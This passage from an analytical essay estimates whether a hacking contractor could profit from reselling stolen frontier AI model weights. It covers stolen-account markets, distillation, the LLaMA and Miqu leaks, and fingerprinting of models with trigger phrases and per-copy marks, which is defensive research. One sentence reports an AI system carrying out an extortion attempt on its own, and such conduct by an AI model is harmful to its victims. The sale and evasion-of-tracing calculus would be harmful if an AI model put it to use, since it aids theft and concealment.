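The square is there because delay reduces both the size of the advantage and the time left to enjoy it.

| Months since release | Four-month lead | Seven-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 73% | 84% |
| 2 | 25% | 51% | 69% |
| 3 | 6% | 33% | 56% |
| 6 | 0% | 2% | 25% |

Stolen weights have an average lead of four months over free downloads, so a contractor who takes three months to find a buyer has lost most of that advantage. The price of a released model would probably fall faster than in the earlier example, where it halves in a year. Open-weight models improve in jumps, so the price could hold for a while and then collapse in a day, and neither the contractor nor his customer can know when.

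The estimate depends on companies continuing to publish their best models. If the leading Chinese developers stopped, the free alternatives would fall further behind and a stolen model would keep its value for longer.

### Stolen accounts at up to 97% off

Criminals who want a frontier model can already buy access to one, often through somebody else's account. On 26 September the Financial Times published an interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group. IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese summary of the interview, says his researchers had found access to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models on sale at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement login if the provider blocks the first.

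A 97% discount would reduce a $200 monthly subscription to $6, but that is the maximum. One marketplace charged 40 to 60% less than the official price, according to Techzine, and a seller quoted in ReliaQuest's *What Threat Actors Are Saying About AI on Dark-Web Forums* offered 80% off.

Sellers can charge so little because someone else pays. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes victims with fraudulent cloud bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Other resellers exploit free trials and credits for new companies, according to ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums*. Some criminals skip the seller and use models that companies have left open to the internet. Markovic's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy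 of this kind and received more than 127,000 requests.

For most gangs, using a stolen account would be cheaper than running stolen weights, even if the weights were free. Renting a server for a model the size of K3 costs about $63,000 a month at November's price. If access through stolen accounts sells at 80% off, the same money buys $317,000 worth at official prices, and at 97% off it buys $2.1 million worth. A gang would have to use more than that each month before renting its own server became cheaper.

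Hijacked servers complicate this comparison. Hultquist said that some criminal and state-backed groups install their own models on companies' machines and leave the victims to pay. A group that does this has almost no running costs, so it could use stolen weights. But it could lose access at any time, and it would be keeping a file worth millions of dollars on a victim's computer.

Someone with an account can also switch to the developer's next model when it comes out, while someone who buys stolen weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft.

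### "Hacker AI" that was an ordinary model

Some criminals pay for models that supposedly have no restrictions. Коммерсантъ's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (1 December 2026) reported on a study of this trade by the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University. Sellers were charging $60 to $700 for supposedly unrestricted AI for cyberattacks. In leaked code from one service, the researchers found an open-weight Mistral model with instructions to pretend to be unrestricted. It answered questions using public articles about security. Some advertised features, including one for writing malware that keeps changing its form, did not exist.

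About 200 of the service's more than 4,000 registered users had paid. If each paid once, and the prices in the study apply to this service, its total revenue was between $12,000 and $140,000. This is only one fraudulent service, so it is little evidence of what criminals would pay for a real frontier model. It does suggest that many of them can't tell a fake from a real one, or don't pay enough to bother checking. A contractor selling genuine weights would compete with sellers who rename freely available models.

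ReliaQuest found that criminals were increasingly choosing open-weight models with the refusals removed. They know these models are weaker than the best closed ones, but choose them because they can run them privately and no provider can shut them down. These are also the main advantages of stolen weights.

### Copying a model through its answers

An AI company that wants a competitor's abilities can distil the competitor's model, which means training its own model on the answers the competitor's model gives. Distillation is often legitimate. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its larger Gemini models into the cheaper Flash versions.

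In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In their advisory, the agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of interactions since late 2024, according to MeriTalk. The advisory also specifies which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies regard distillation as a critical part of China's AI industrial policy, CyberScoop reported. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, China's embassy called it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

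Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Fox News. If we assume that each exchange produced 1,000 tokens and that a million tokens cost $25, 16 million exchanges would have cost about $400,000 at full price. This estimate suggests that a company could question a model on this scale for much less than the $2 million in the first section's example.

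Distillation is an imperfect substitute for the weights. The company still needs a good model of its own to train and the computers to train it on. It gets only what the original model's answers reveal, so it learns less about that model's design. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their progress came from distillation. But the company can sell the resulting model openly, whereas it would have to hide the origin of a model based on stolen weights.

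Distillation could also reduce what other buyers would pay for stolen weights. Moonshot and Z.AI, which make K3 and GLM, are on the agencies' list, and both publish their weights. If the accusations are true, any government or gang can already download some of what these companies learned from closed models. American developers are trying to stop distillation. If they succeed, open-weight models may fall further behind, which would make stolen weights more valuable, so a developer that blocks distillation has more reason to guard its weights.

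### When a buyer would still pay a premium

Stolen weights most clearly offer something people can't already get when the model is unreleased. Nobody can buy a stolen account for it, and competitors can't distil it because they can't query it. If a developer keeps a model to itself for six months, and free models catch up four months after its release, a thief who takes it at the start has ten months before free models match it. After two months, 64% of the benefit remains, compared with 25% for a model that was already public when he stole it. Tech Jacks Solutions repeats Epoch AI's caveat that published comparisons can't include unreleased models, so free models may be more than four months behind.

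The patron would probably guard an unreleased model most closely, though, for the same reasons.

A sudden improvement can make a model's stolen weights worth buying for a time, even after the model is released. In April 2026, AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model it had tested by July performed like closed models from the previous November and February. A buyer who can't use the closed model therefore has nothing comparable for a few months after such a jump, and the contractor would have to steal the weights and find a customer in that time.

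Some buyers want to do things that providers block. Moonshot included security tasks in its programming tests and counted how often the closed models refused them. Out of 80 tasks, Claude Fable 5 refused one and fell back to another model on 13, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused ten. Someone with the weights could train the model further to remove such limits, as Nevo said, and no provider would see their questions.

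Criminals pay for fewer restrictions, but not very much. Providers offer verified security teams special accounts with more freedom to do hacking work. ReliaQuest saw a seller raise the price of such accounts from $140 to $600 because of high demand, though it could not confirm that they were genuine. For the $2 million in the first section's example, a gang could buy more than 3,000 accounts at the higher price, which would allow for many replacements when the provider noticed the abuse.

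A government hacking agency has more reason to pay for stolen weights than a gang that sends fraudulent emails. The agency runs operations that providers would block, and it can't let a foreign company read its questions. An open-weight model with the refusals removed solves both problems, but it is about six or seven months behind the newest closed models in hacking. If the agency's targets use those closed models to find and fix their own flaws, those months could be worth millions of dollars to the agency, though they would make little difference to the gang.

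## The LLaMA and Miqu leaks and the tracing of copied models

A contractor who finds a buyer also has to consider whether anyone could trace the model back to him. The best real examples are the leaks of the weights of Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and Mistral's Miqu in 2024. Neither seems to have involved hackers or money, but in both cases the developer had a good clue about where the leak began.

### LLaMA

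Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. On 3 March someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

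The leaker had apparently left a personal download link from Meta in the torrent by mistake. A programmer who calls himself shawwn found it while waiting for his own download, which was going to take more than 16 hours. He used the link to download the weights straight from Meta at 220 megabytes a second and was trying out the model within about half an hour. He then made the link public, and Meta closed it within two hours. He spent another 90 minutes copying the weights to a storage service that charges nothing for downloads, and he assumed thousands of people got the model from there.

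Meta asked websites to remove the copies. On 20 March, Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice about shawwn's repository, which held a script for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories, most of them copies of the first. This made LLaMA harder to find on GitHub, but 17 days had passed since the leak, and CyberScoop had already described the model as easy to download through various torrents. A takedown request also can't remove a copy from somebody's own disk.

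The leak did not deter Meta from sharing its research, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2023 the company published the weights of Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed many commercial uses.

Meta probably could have traced the leaked link. As shawwn pointed out, it only had to look up the link in its list of those it had sent out. But Meta has never publicly named the leaker or said whether it identified them. It told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". If the leaker had applied under a false name or borrowed a researcher's link, Meta would have traced the link to the wrong person.

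### Miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted a model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. According to VentureBeat, people soon noticed that it used the same prompt format as Mistral's models. Some wondered whether "Miqu" stood for "Mistral quantised", meaning compressed to use fewer bits per parameter. The model also scored close to GPT-4 on one test, which attracted more attention.

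Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and said the leaked copy was an old model, quantised and watermarked. A watermark here is a hidden feature that lets the developer recognise its model. Mensch left a comment under the model suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", but did not demand its removal.

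Someone else asked for the model's removal in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Ethical issue(s)*. Other users answered that they would upload it again or share it as a torrent. One repeated a joke inviting the complainer to "report your ethical considerations to my download folder".

Mensch's statement suggests Mistral knew which customer the copy had come from. A different watermark for each customer would explain this, but he did not say the watermark had identified anyone. Mistral had given the model to only a few customers, so it could have asked them, or the customer may have admitted it. Mistral has not publicly said who the customer was, how the watermark worked, whether each customer had a different one, or what happened to the employee. The Miqu leak is therefore good evidence that a developer can recognise its own leaked model, but weak evidence that a watermark can show who leaked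 it.

Neither company had much reason to pursue the leaker publicly. Meta was already sharing LLaMA with researchers, and Mensch said Mistral had distributed its old model "quite openly". The developer of a stolen frontier model would probably investigate much harder.

### Cheap copies and unprovable deletion

Copying weights costs almost nothing compared with what they might sell for. The four LLaMA models together have about 117 billion parameters, which take up 235 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The table compares them with two models from the previous section. It uses shawwn's download speed and assumes that a hard disk costs roughly $30 per terabyte.

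| Model | Size | Time to copy | Disk space |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, all four models | 0.235 TB | 18 minutes | $7 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 2 hours | $47 |
| Imaginary closed model, at 8 bits | 10 TB | 13 hours | $300 |

Even if disks were ten times as expensive, storing the largest model would cost only $3,000, or 0.15% of the $2 million price in the first section's example. So a contractor who is unsure whether he will ever sell has little financial reason to delete his copy.

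The contractor also can't prove that he has deleted his copy of the weights. Someone who has a copy can prove it by giving the values of a few thousand weights that a tester picks at random. No similar test can prove that someone doesn't have a copy, because a person who has one can always answer as if he didn't.

A patron would learn more from a surprise search than from watching the contractor wipe one disk, because he could have a copy on another. Suppose the patron thinks there is a 30% chance that he has a hidden copy. If a search has a 40% chance of finding such a copy and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 20%. The patron would have to repeat these searches for as long as the model was worth selling, and they could still miss a copy kept at an employee's home.

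### Three questions about a leaked model

When a model turns up where it shouldn't be, an investigator may want to know whose model it is, which copy leaked and who passed it on. Answering one often doesn't answer the others.

| Question | LLaMA | Miqu | Weights stolen by a contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose model is it? | Meta's | Mistral's, as users guessed and Mensch confirmed | The developer can tell if it can test the model |
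| Which copy leaked? | Probably the one behind the personal link | An early-access customer's | The developer can tell if it marked each copy differently |
| Who passed it on? | Not public | An unnamed employee of the customer | The contractor, a colleague, someone at the patron or another thief |

Engineers have made a lot of progress on the first two questions. They use fingerprints, features that reveal where a model came from. Some fingerprints arise naturally in training, and developers plant others.

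### Trigger phrases

A developer can train its model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase. If someone publishes a stolen copy or offers access to it online, the developer can enter the phrase and check for that answer. Banerjee mentions this as one easy way to recognise a stolen model.

A developer needs more than one phrase, because an unrelated model might give the same answer by chance. The developer may also have to reveal a phrase to prove its case, and that phrase is then no longer secret. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore tried to plant as many as possible. They put 24,576 phrases into Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, without much loss of performance. Earlier methods could plant a few hundred at most before the model got noticeably worse.

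The researchers' phrases look like ordinary questions, and the planted answers are sensible but uncommon. To choose an answer, the researchers had the model rank the possible next words by probability, skipped the most likely words that together made up 80% of the probability, and picked one of the next three at random. Training the model to give such an answer changes it less than training it to give a completely random one.

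The random choice also limits false alarms. An unrelated model can't know which of the three words the developer picked, so it has at most a one in three chance of giving the right one. If the developer tests M phrases and claims the model as its own when more than m answers match, the chance of a false alarm is at most

exp(−(2/M)(m − M/3)²).

The table shows this limit for a developer that requires more than half of the answers to match.

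| Phrases tested | Highest possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 57% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 100 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 0.0015% |

The actual rate is probably much lower, because the planted answers are usually unlikely. The original model gave them an average probability of only 1.4%. Requiring half to match also seems realistic, since more than 60% of the 8,192 phrases that Nasery and colleagues planted still worked after they trained the model further on unrelated data.

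Some planted marks make a model worse. In *Language Model Fingerprinting Requires Rethinking Watermark Teachers*, Hwang, Nasery and colleagues (2026) re-examined a method that trains a model to favour certain words when it writes in a particular language, such as French. The marked model answered 61% of French test questions correctly, compared with 64% for the original, but the average score an AI judge gave its French stories fell from 7.76 to 3.73. A weaker mark did less damage but was harder to detect. Hwang and colleagues got better results by favouring the chosen words only where the model's top word choices were almost equally likely, and by combining evidence from many answers.

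A frontier developer might therefore hesitate to add a mark that could annoy paying customers. It can also look for fingerprints the model already has.

### Natural fingerprints

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, divides natural fingerprints into features of a model's weights, internal activity and answers. Comparing weights requires the suspect file, and studying internal activity usually requires some access to the model's workings. If the model runs on somebody else's server, the developer may be able to examine only its answers.

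A developer that knows the order of its training data can use that order as a fingerprint, without planting anything in the model. Models tend to retain text from late in training better than text from early on. If the developer shuffled the data at random, an unrelated model should not show the same pattern. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) tested this on more than 40 modified versions of models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six cases, the chance of so close a match by luck was at most about one in 100 million.

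Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, traced modified copies of models by their slight preferences between words. For each of five models, they designed 300 prompts that each led the model to narrowly favour one of two words, then checked whether suspect models had the same preferences. Among about 700 modified versions of the five models, the method recognised 81% to 98% from their answers alone, depending on the original model and the kind of modification. It wrongly matched between 0 and 1.5% of unrelated models, while two older methods wrongly matched more than half in some tests.

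Even a 1.5% false-alarm rate causes trouble when a developer tests many models. If it tests 1,000 models and only one is stolen, it should expect about 15 false alarms. If the test had a 90% chance of recognising the stolen one, only about 6% of matches would be correct. The developer would have to check each match with a different test.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that false alarms can happen when separate companies build models that behave alike. Distillation is another likely cause. A patron that mistook a distilled model for a copy of the one its contractor had stolen might punish him for a sale he never made. *DistDNA* (2026) recommends against accusing a company of copying weights because of similar answers alone, and asks for documents or evidence from the weights themselves.

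### Marks that differ between copies

A fingerprint that is the same in every copy shows whose model it is but not which copy leaked. To trace the leaked copy, a developer can plant a different fingerprint, or per-copy mark, in each one. Nasery and colleagues tested this with 2,048 copies, giving each a random selection of trigger phrases. To identify a leaked copy, the developer tries all the phrases on it and looks for the copy whose selection best fits the answers.

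Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, cite the LLaMA and Miqu leaks as reasons to mark each copy individually. Their method is for mixture-of-experts models such as Kimi K3, which use only a few of their experts for each token. Secret phrases change which experts the model uses, and the choice of experts represents a code of 16 symbols. Each symbol has four possible values, so there are about 4.3 billion possible codes.

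The researchers tested the method on five models with 7 to 30 billion parameters. With access to the weights, they matched every copy to the right customer, even with 10,000 customers. With only the text of the model's answers, they recovered 234 of 240 codes in full, using 128 questions per copy. The marked models kept about 97% of the originals' accuracy on ordinary tasks. There were no false alarms, but the test included only five unmarked models, the originals, which is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent.

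Kimi K3 has about 90 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, so a frontier developer would have to check that the method still works at that size. Someone determined to hide a copy can also weaken its fingerprint by altering the weights, so failing to find a match doesn't prove that a model wasn't copied.

### Who passed it on?

Per-copy marks are less useful against a contractor than against a careless customer. Suppose a developer gives differently marked copies to three cloud companies, and the contractor steals one company's copy. He delivers the weights to his patron and secretly sells them to somebody else. The patron, the contractor and the buyer then have copies with the same mark, as does any employee of the contractor who kept one. If the developer tests one of these copies, it learns which cloud company lost the weights, but not who stole or resold them.

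Even a leak by an insider can leave thousands of suspects. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that outsiders had used a vendor's systems to access Claude Mythos Preview, which it had offered to about 40 companies. A security executive told Fortune (2026) that thousands of people at those companies probably had access. The report concerned use of the model, not possession of its weights. But if a marked copy of the weights leaked from a large company, the developer would have a similar number of suspects.

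All these methods also require either the file or the model's answers, and a private buyer, such as a government that runs the model only for its own staff, may provide neither. Nasery and colleagues assume that whoever has a copy will offer it to the public. The Peter Williams case began when some of his employer's code turned up with a foreign broker. A private sale of weights might likewise stay secret until someone offered the file again or disclosed the sale.

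The contractor's risk therefore depends heavily on his customer. Suppose the developer recognises its model 95% of the time when it can test it, and then says so publicly. Suppose also that the patron then finds the right seller half the time, and punishes half of the sellers it finds. If the buyer has an 80% chance of exposing the model, for example by selling access to it, the contractor's risk of punishment is 19%, well above the 10% break-even risk in the first section's example. If the buyer is a secretive government with only a 10% chance of exposing the model, his risk is 2.4%. A perfect fingerprint would raise that only to 2.5%, because the developer would still seldom have a model to test.

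### What a patron could find out

The patron knows things that the developer may not, including that a theft took place, whom it hired, when the weights arrived and probably which of the developer's systems they came from. If the developer announces that it has found a copy taken from a particular data centre, the patron can tell whether its own contractor broke in there.

The patron also has the stolen file, so if it obtains the leaked one, it can compare the two number by number without knowing the developer's secret phrases. If they are identical, both probably came from the same marked copy. If they differ, the leak may have come from another theft, or someone may have changed the weights since.

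A patron could also plant its own marks in the copies it makes after delivery. If a leaked copy had one of these marks, the patron would know to look among its own staff. If it had none, the contractor would be a more likely source. But the patron can't mark a copy the contractor made before handing over the weights.

These clues can narrow the search without settling it. Suppose the patron initially puts the chance that the leak came from its contractor's firm at 50%, from its own staff at 20% and from another group of thieves at 30%. The leaked copy lacks the patron's mark, and the patron trusts the mark enough to rule out its own staff. The file is also identical to the one the contractor delivered. If another group had only a one in three chance of stealing that same version, the chance that the leak came from the contractor's firm rises to 83%.

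If the firm has ten members and nothing else sets them apart, each has only about an 8% chance of being the seller. To find out more, the patron would have to question them, search their equipment and look for unexplained money. A developer in another country could hardly do any of this without help from the firm's local police, who would probably answer to the same government that ordered the theft. The patron could instead punish the whole firm, but if only one member had sold the weights, it would also lose the nine hackers who hadn't.

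## An estimate for a contractor holding frontier weights

Suppose a contractor has stolen a frontier model, delivered it to his patron and secretly kept a copy. The first section's formula can show roughly which sales would be worth the risk to him. The figures for it have to come from sales of other things, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed theft of any model's weights as of December 2025.

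The table compares three possible sales. It assumes that punishment would cost the contractor $10 million whoever the buyer is.

| Buyer | Price | Chance of payment | Cost of selling | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | $100,000 | 50% | $10,000 | 0.4% |
| Broker | $4 million | 50% | $0.1 million | 19% |
| Another state | $100 million | 20% | $1 million | 190% |

Every input is an assumption. The $10 million loss matches the restitution an American court ordered Peter Williams to pay his former employers. It also falls between the two earlier estimates of his total loss, $6.9 million and $18.2 million.

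The criminal price is a guess based on advertisements for stolen code. TeamPCP asked $25,000 for Mistral's repositories and at least $50,000 for about 4,000 repositories from GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). Weights should be worth more than code to someone who wants to run a model. But neither offer has a known buyer, so even assuming a 50% chance of payment is generous.

The broker's price is the total Williams's contracts promised him, "up to" $4 million according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He is known to have collected about a third of it, so a 50% chance assumes the contractor does somewhat better. Williams also had to supply eight tools for that money, while the contractor has only one file. At $2 million, the most Williams was promised for a single tool, the break-even risk falls to 9%.

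The $100 million comes from Banerjee's blog post. It matches the usual figure for what Libya paid Khan, but this is weak support because Khan supplied machines and parts as well as designs. He had three confirmed customers, and at least three other governments reportedly turned him down or bought nothing. An unknown hacker would probably succeed less often, so the estimate uses 20%. The $1 million for middlemen, travel and a demonstration of the model has no close precedent.

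A risk can't exceed 100%, so a figure of 190% means that the contractor would gain on average even if he were certain to be caught. He expects to clear $19 million, nearly twice what he would lose if punished. To deter him, the patron would have to threaten a loss of more than $19 million if it always caught resellers, or more than $190 million if it caught one in ten.

The actual risk depends on the buyer. In the previous section's example, it was 19% for a buyer who would probably expose the model and 2.4% for a secretive government. If criminals and brokers belong to the first group, the contractor loses about $1.9 million on average by selling to criminals and breaks even by selling through a broker. He earns almost $19 million by selling to the government, which can also pay the most.

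### Which input matters most

| Change | Criminals | Broker | Another state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 19% | 190% |
| Price falls by 90% | Not worth selling | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of payment halves | 0.15% | 9% | 90% |
| Cost of selling doubles | 0.3% | 18% | 180% |
| Loss if punished rises to $50 million | 0.08% | 3.8% | 38% |

The formula multiplies the price by the chance of payment, so halving either has the same effect. In practice the price matters more because it is more uncertain. The highest price in the first table is 1,000 times the lowest, while raising the chance of payment from the level assumed for a state sale to 100% would only multiply the estimate by five.

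Selling costs matter only when the price is low. If criminals offered $20,000, a little less than TeamPCP wanted for Mistral's code, the contractor would just cover his costs, and any risk of punishment would make the sale a mistake.

The loss from punishment can also be much smaller than $10 million. The freelancer in the i-Soon example had at most $400,000 in future fees to lose. If he feared nothing else, selling to criminals would be worthwhile as long as the risk of punishment was no more than 10%. A patron might therefore have more to fear from a badly paid junior hacker than from the firm's owner, even though the owner could probably find a richer buyer.

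### Where dollars mislead

In the estimate for a state, $100 million is worth 25 times as much as $4 million, which is doubtful for one person. If every dollar beyond the first $10 million were worth a tenth as much to the contractor, $100 million would count as $19 million, and his break-even risk would fall from 190% to 28%.

He could also lose the money he had made. Williams put $300,000 in cash towards a house in Washington, completing the purchase days before he met FBI agents in summer 2025, and had to give it up about two months later, as Zetter Zero Day reported. If punishment includes confiscating the proceeds, and the contractor is equally likely to be caught whether or not the buyer pays, the break-even risk becomes

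d* = (sP − C) / (F + sP).

That gives 63% for the state sale, 16% for the broker and still 0.4% for criminals. This version can't give a figure above 100%, because a contractor who is certain to be caught has nothing to gain.

Prison is harder to put a dollar value on. Williams's 87-month sentence cost him about $5.6 million in salary, by the earlier estimate. The same sentence would cost a hacker who earns $50,000 a year about $360,000, but he would hardly find prison 15 times easier to bear. A patron that judged deterrence by lost income would therefore underestimate how much its junior hackers fear prison.

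If execution is treated as equivalent to a $50 million loss, as in the earlier example, the table implies that the contractor would accept up to a 38% chance of it to sell to a state, which hardly anyone would do. Many people probably have a limit, perhaps a 1% or 2% chance of execution, above which no price would persuade them. Past some price, a higher offer makes no difference to them, and their decision depends on how likely they think the patron is to find out.

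Accounting for both the $50 million loss and the lower value of very large sums reduces the break-even risk for the state sale to 5.6%. That is still above the 2.4% risk from a secretive buyer, so the sale still looks worthwhile, but the gap is small and both numbers rest on guesses.

### Would another state pay $100 million?

Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but he gives no calculation and immediately doubts the estimate. One reason is that open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind the frontier, so stolen weights add little. He also refers to two earlier points in his post, that thieves would not profit from selling public access to the model and that a buyer would learn little about AI research from the weights alone. Competition from free models seems the strongest of these objections.

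Sella Nevo puts the value higher. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, he said weights are worth at least hundreds of millions of dollars, since a thief avoids the cost of training and of hiring the people who do it. But a buyer can also avoid most of those costs by downloading Kimi K3 for free. The developer's spending would be a good guide to the price only if the buyer had no cheaper way to get a similar model.

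Nevo also thought that theft might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, and Gekker and colleagues warn that it could erase years of technological advantage. Such long leads are hard to reconcile with free models being four months behind. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Open Questions On Open Weights* estimates the gap at about six months and says it has been stable for several years. A lead of years would make more sense if the best open-weight developers stopped publishing, or if the stolen model helped the buyer build better ones.

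The second possibility is the best argument for a high price, and Banerjee makes it himself. He imagines an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A country that stole it could speed up its own laboratories and perhaps overtake the leader. The Cipher Brief, a security news site, adds that Chinese companies could distil unreleased American models into smaller, cheaper ones, which would reduce the effect of American restrictions on chip exports. In both cases the buyer would keep some of the benefit after the stolen model was out of date.

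Stolen weights offer less if the model has been released, because others can already distil it. The American agencies also named Grok as a target in their September accusation, according to eSecurity Planet, so Chinese companies may already be distilling most of the leading American models.

Banerjee doubts the weights' value for research because they reveal little beyond a model's architecture. A reader of his post replied that they might also reveal some of the training data. Banerjee thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's other secrets. A contractor who kept those secrets too would have more to offer a state laboratory than the weights alone.

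A rough calculation shows what a buyer would have to believe to pay $100 million. Suppose a new model is worth a dollars a month to the buyer, and this benefit shrinks steadily to zero over L months as free models catch up. If the buyer gets the model after t months and splits the remaining benefit equally with the seller, the price is

a(L − t)² / 4L.

If an unreleased model has a ten-month lead and reaches the buyer after two months, a price of $100 million requires a benefit of about $63 million a month at the start. That is slightly more than Mistral's computing for Large 4 would have cost at rental prices, which is about $55 million. A state with large AI laboratories might believe that a stolen model would save it that much every month, but a state without them would have little apparent reason to believe this.

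The table applies the same starting benefit to other cases, again with a 20% chance of payment, a $1 million selling cost and a $10 million loss.

| Model | Lead over free models | Delay before sale | Price | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | 10 months | 2 months | $100 million | 190% |
| Unreleased | 10 months | 5 months | $39 million | 68% |
| Released | 4 months | 1 month | $35 million | 60% |
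| Released | 4 months | 3 months | $3.9 million | Not worth selling |

The prices for released models are probably too high, because the buyer could pay for ordinary access instead. An unreleased model may also be further ahead, which would widen the difference in price. So $100 million is conceivable for a recent, unreleased model, but not for one the public has used for a few months.

The contractor would have few possible buyers. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build AGI, meaning AI that can do most things as well as people can, would want the weights. A Chinese contractor would then have almost nobody to sell to except American allies, so the 20% estimate for his chance of payment might be far too high. A Russian or North Korean contractor could try China, which has laboratories that could use the model and no obvious reason to report him to Washington. China might still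 tell the government he works for, if it valued good relations with that government more than the weights.

### Keeping the copy and using it

A contractor who can't find a safe buyer might keep the weights as insurance against his patron. If the patron arrested him, he could threaten to publish them and end its exclusive access. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the patron will turn on him, which would cost him $10 million, and that keeping a copy would halve that chance. The copy is then worth $0.5 million to him. But if there is more than a 5% chance that the patron will find the copy and punish him as if he had sold it, he would be safer without it.

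The threat also gets weaker as free models catch up, and a patron that hears of it has a reason to arrest the contractor before he can act. Khan's protection came from what he knew about the generals, not from a hidden store of centrifuges. Proof that the patron ordered the theft would give a contractor similar protection, which wouldn't weaken as newer models came out.

Unless suspicion fades very quickly, a contractor who waits to sell loses more from the falling price than he gains in safety. By the calculation above, an unreleased model that would sell for $100 million after two months would sell for about $6 million after eight months, and the break-even risk would drop from 190% to 2.5%.

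He could also use the model for his own hacking. No buyer would know about the copy, but he might not make much money from it. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who used AI to get into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks, and another, in Ethiopia, who broke into at least 14 companies. Both struggled to make money from their access. In another case, an AI system ran an extortion attempt by itself. It encrypted the victims' files without saving the keys and asked for payment to an example address copied from bitcoin's documentation.

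Established criminals do better because they already know how to get paid. Uren reports that a hacking operation linked to two ransomware groups has used AI to attack more victims, to make up for the growing number who refuse to pay. A contractor may find it easier to make money, because his patron already pays him for stolen data. Renting a server for a model the size of Kimi K3 costs about $760,000 a year. Selling ten or eleven extra inboxes at i-Soon's top price would cover that.

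A free model would need much the same hardware, though, so the contractor should count only the extra break-ins that the stolen model makes possible. If the newest closed models are six months ahead in hacking, the stolen model could give him a useful advantage for that long. The patron might not object, since it would get more data, but it would object if he ran the model on rented machines from which somebody else could steal it.

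### Demanding payment from the developer

In the closest known attempt to extort money for stolen AI models, a group called FulcrumSec demanded $25 million from the drug company Novo Nordisk in June 2026 for data that the group said included 33 trained models. These were specialised models for work such as drug research, not frontier models. Information Age reported that the models and 75 datasets made up 1.06 of the 1.3 terabytes FulcrumSec claimed to have stolen. Novo Nordisk confirmed a break-in but not that the group had its models.

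FulcrumSec said the company kept it talking for several weeks while preparing to announce the breach, then refused to pay. But the group also told Reuters that the company first replied on 3 June, eight days before the announcement.

The thieves didn't seem to know what their models were worth. They published three as samples and admitted that "99% of what these models are capable of is over our heads". They had used AI agents to analyse the models, according to Uren, and claimed the stolen data could save a competitor three to five years of development. A contractor who had stolen a general-purpose model could demonstrate its value much more easily, because the developer already knows what it can do.

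After the refusal, FulcrumSec said it was exploring private sales of some of the data but would prefer to give data away as a warning to future victims who might not pay (Claims Journal (2026)). It published 264 gigabytes and held back most of the AI files. Threatening to publish makes sense for a gang that expects to extort more companies, but a contractor who plans only one extortion has little to gain from publishing after a refusal, and the developer may guess this.

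Most victims of this kind of extortion don't pay. Coveware (2026), a company that helps victims deal with extortionists, found that a record low of 15% of its clients paid in the second quarter of 2026 when thieves had stolen data without also locking their files. Its *Cyber Extortion Review* put the average payment that quarter at $1.9 million, up 176%, partly because of a few very large payments over stolen data.

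With a 15% chance of receiving $1.9 million and a cost of $0.1 million, extortion breaks even at a risk of about 2%. With FulcrumSec's $25 million, it breaks even at 37%. The second estimate is generous, because a larger demand is probably less likely to succeed. A frontier developer has more to lose than most victims and might pay more, but it would have little reason to trust the thief. SecurityWeek reported that companies have learned that payment does not stop thieves from keeping, leaking or reusing what they took. The Snowflake and Salesforce customers that ShinyHunters attacked rarely paid.

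Here the developer would get even less for its money. The patron already has the weights, so they wouldn't be secret again even if the contractor deleted his own copy. To have any chance of a large payment, he would have to keep the developer from learning that the patron has them.

The demand would also reveal the theft. The developer would probably call the police and improve its security. Banerjee notes that, for this reason, a state might get only one chance to steal a model. The patron would know whom it had hired and could lose access to the next model. The contractor should therefore expect the chance of punishment to be well above 37%, which makes extortion a worse choice than a quiet sale.

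### What would change the sums

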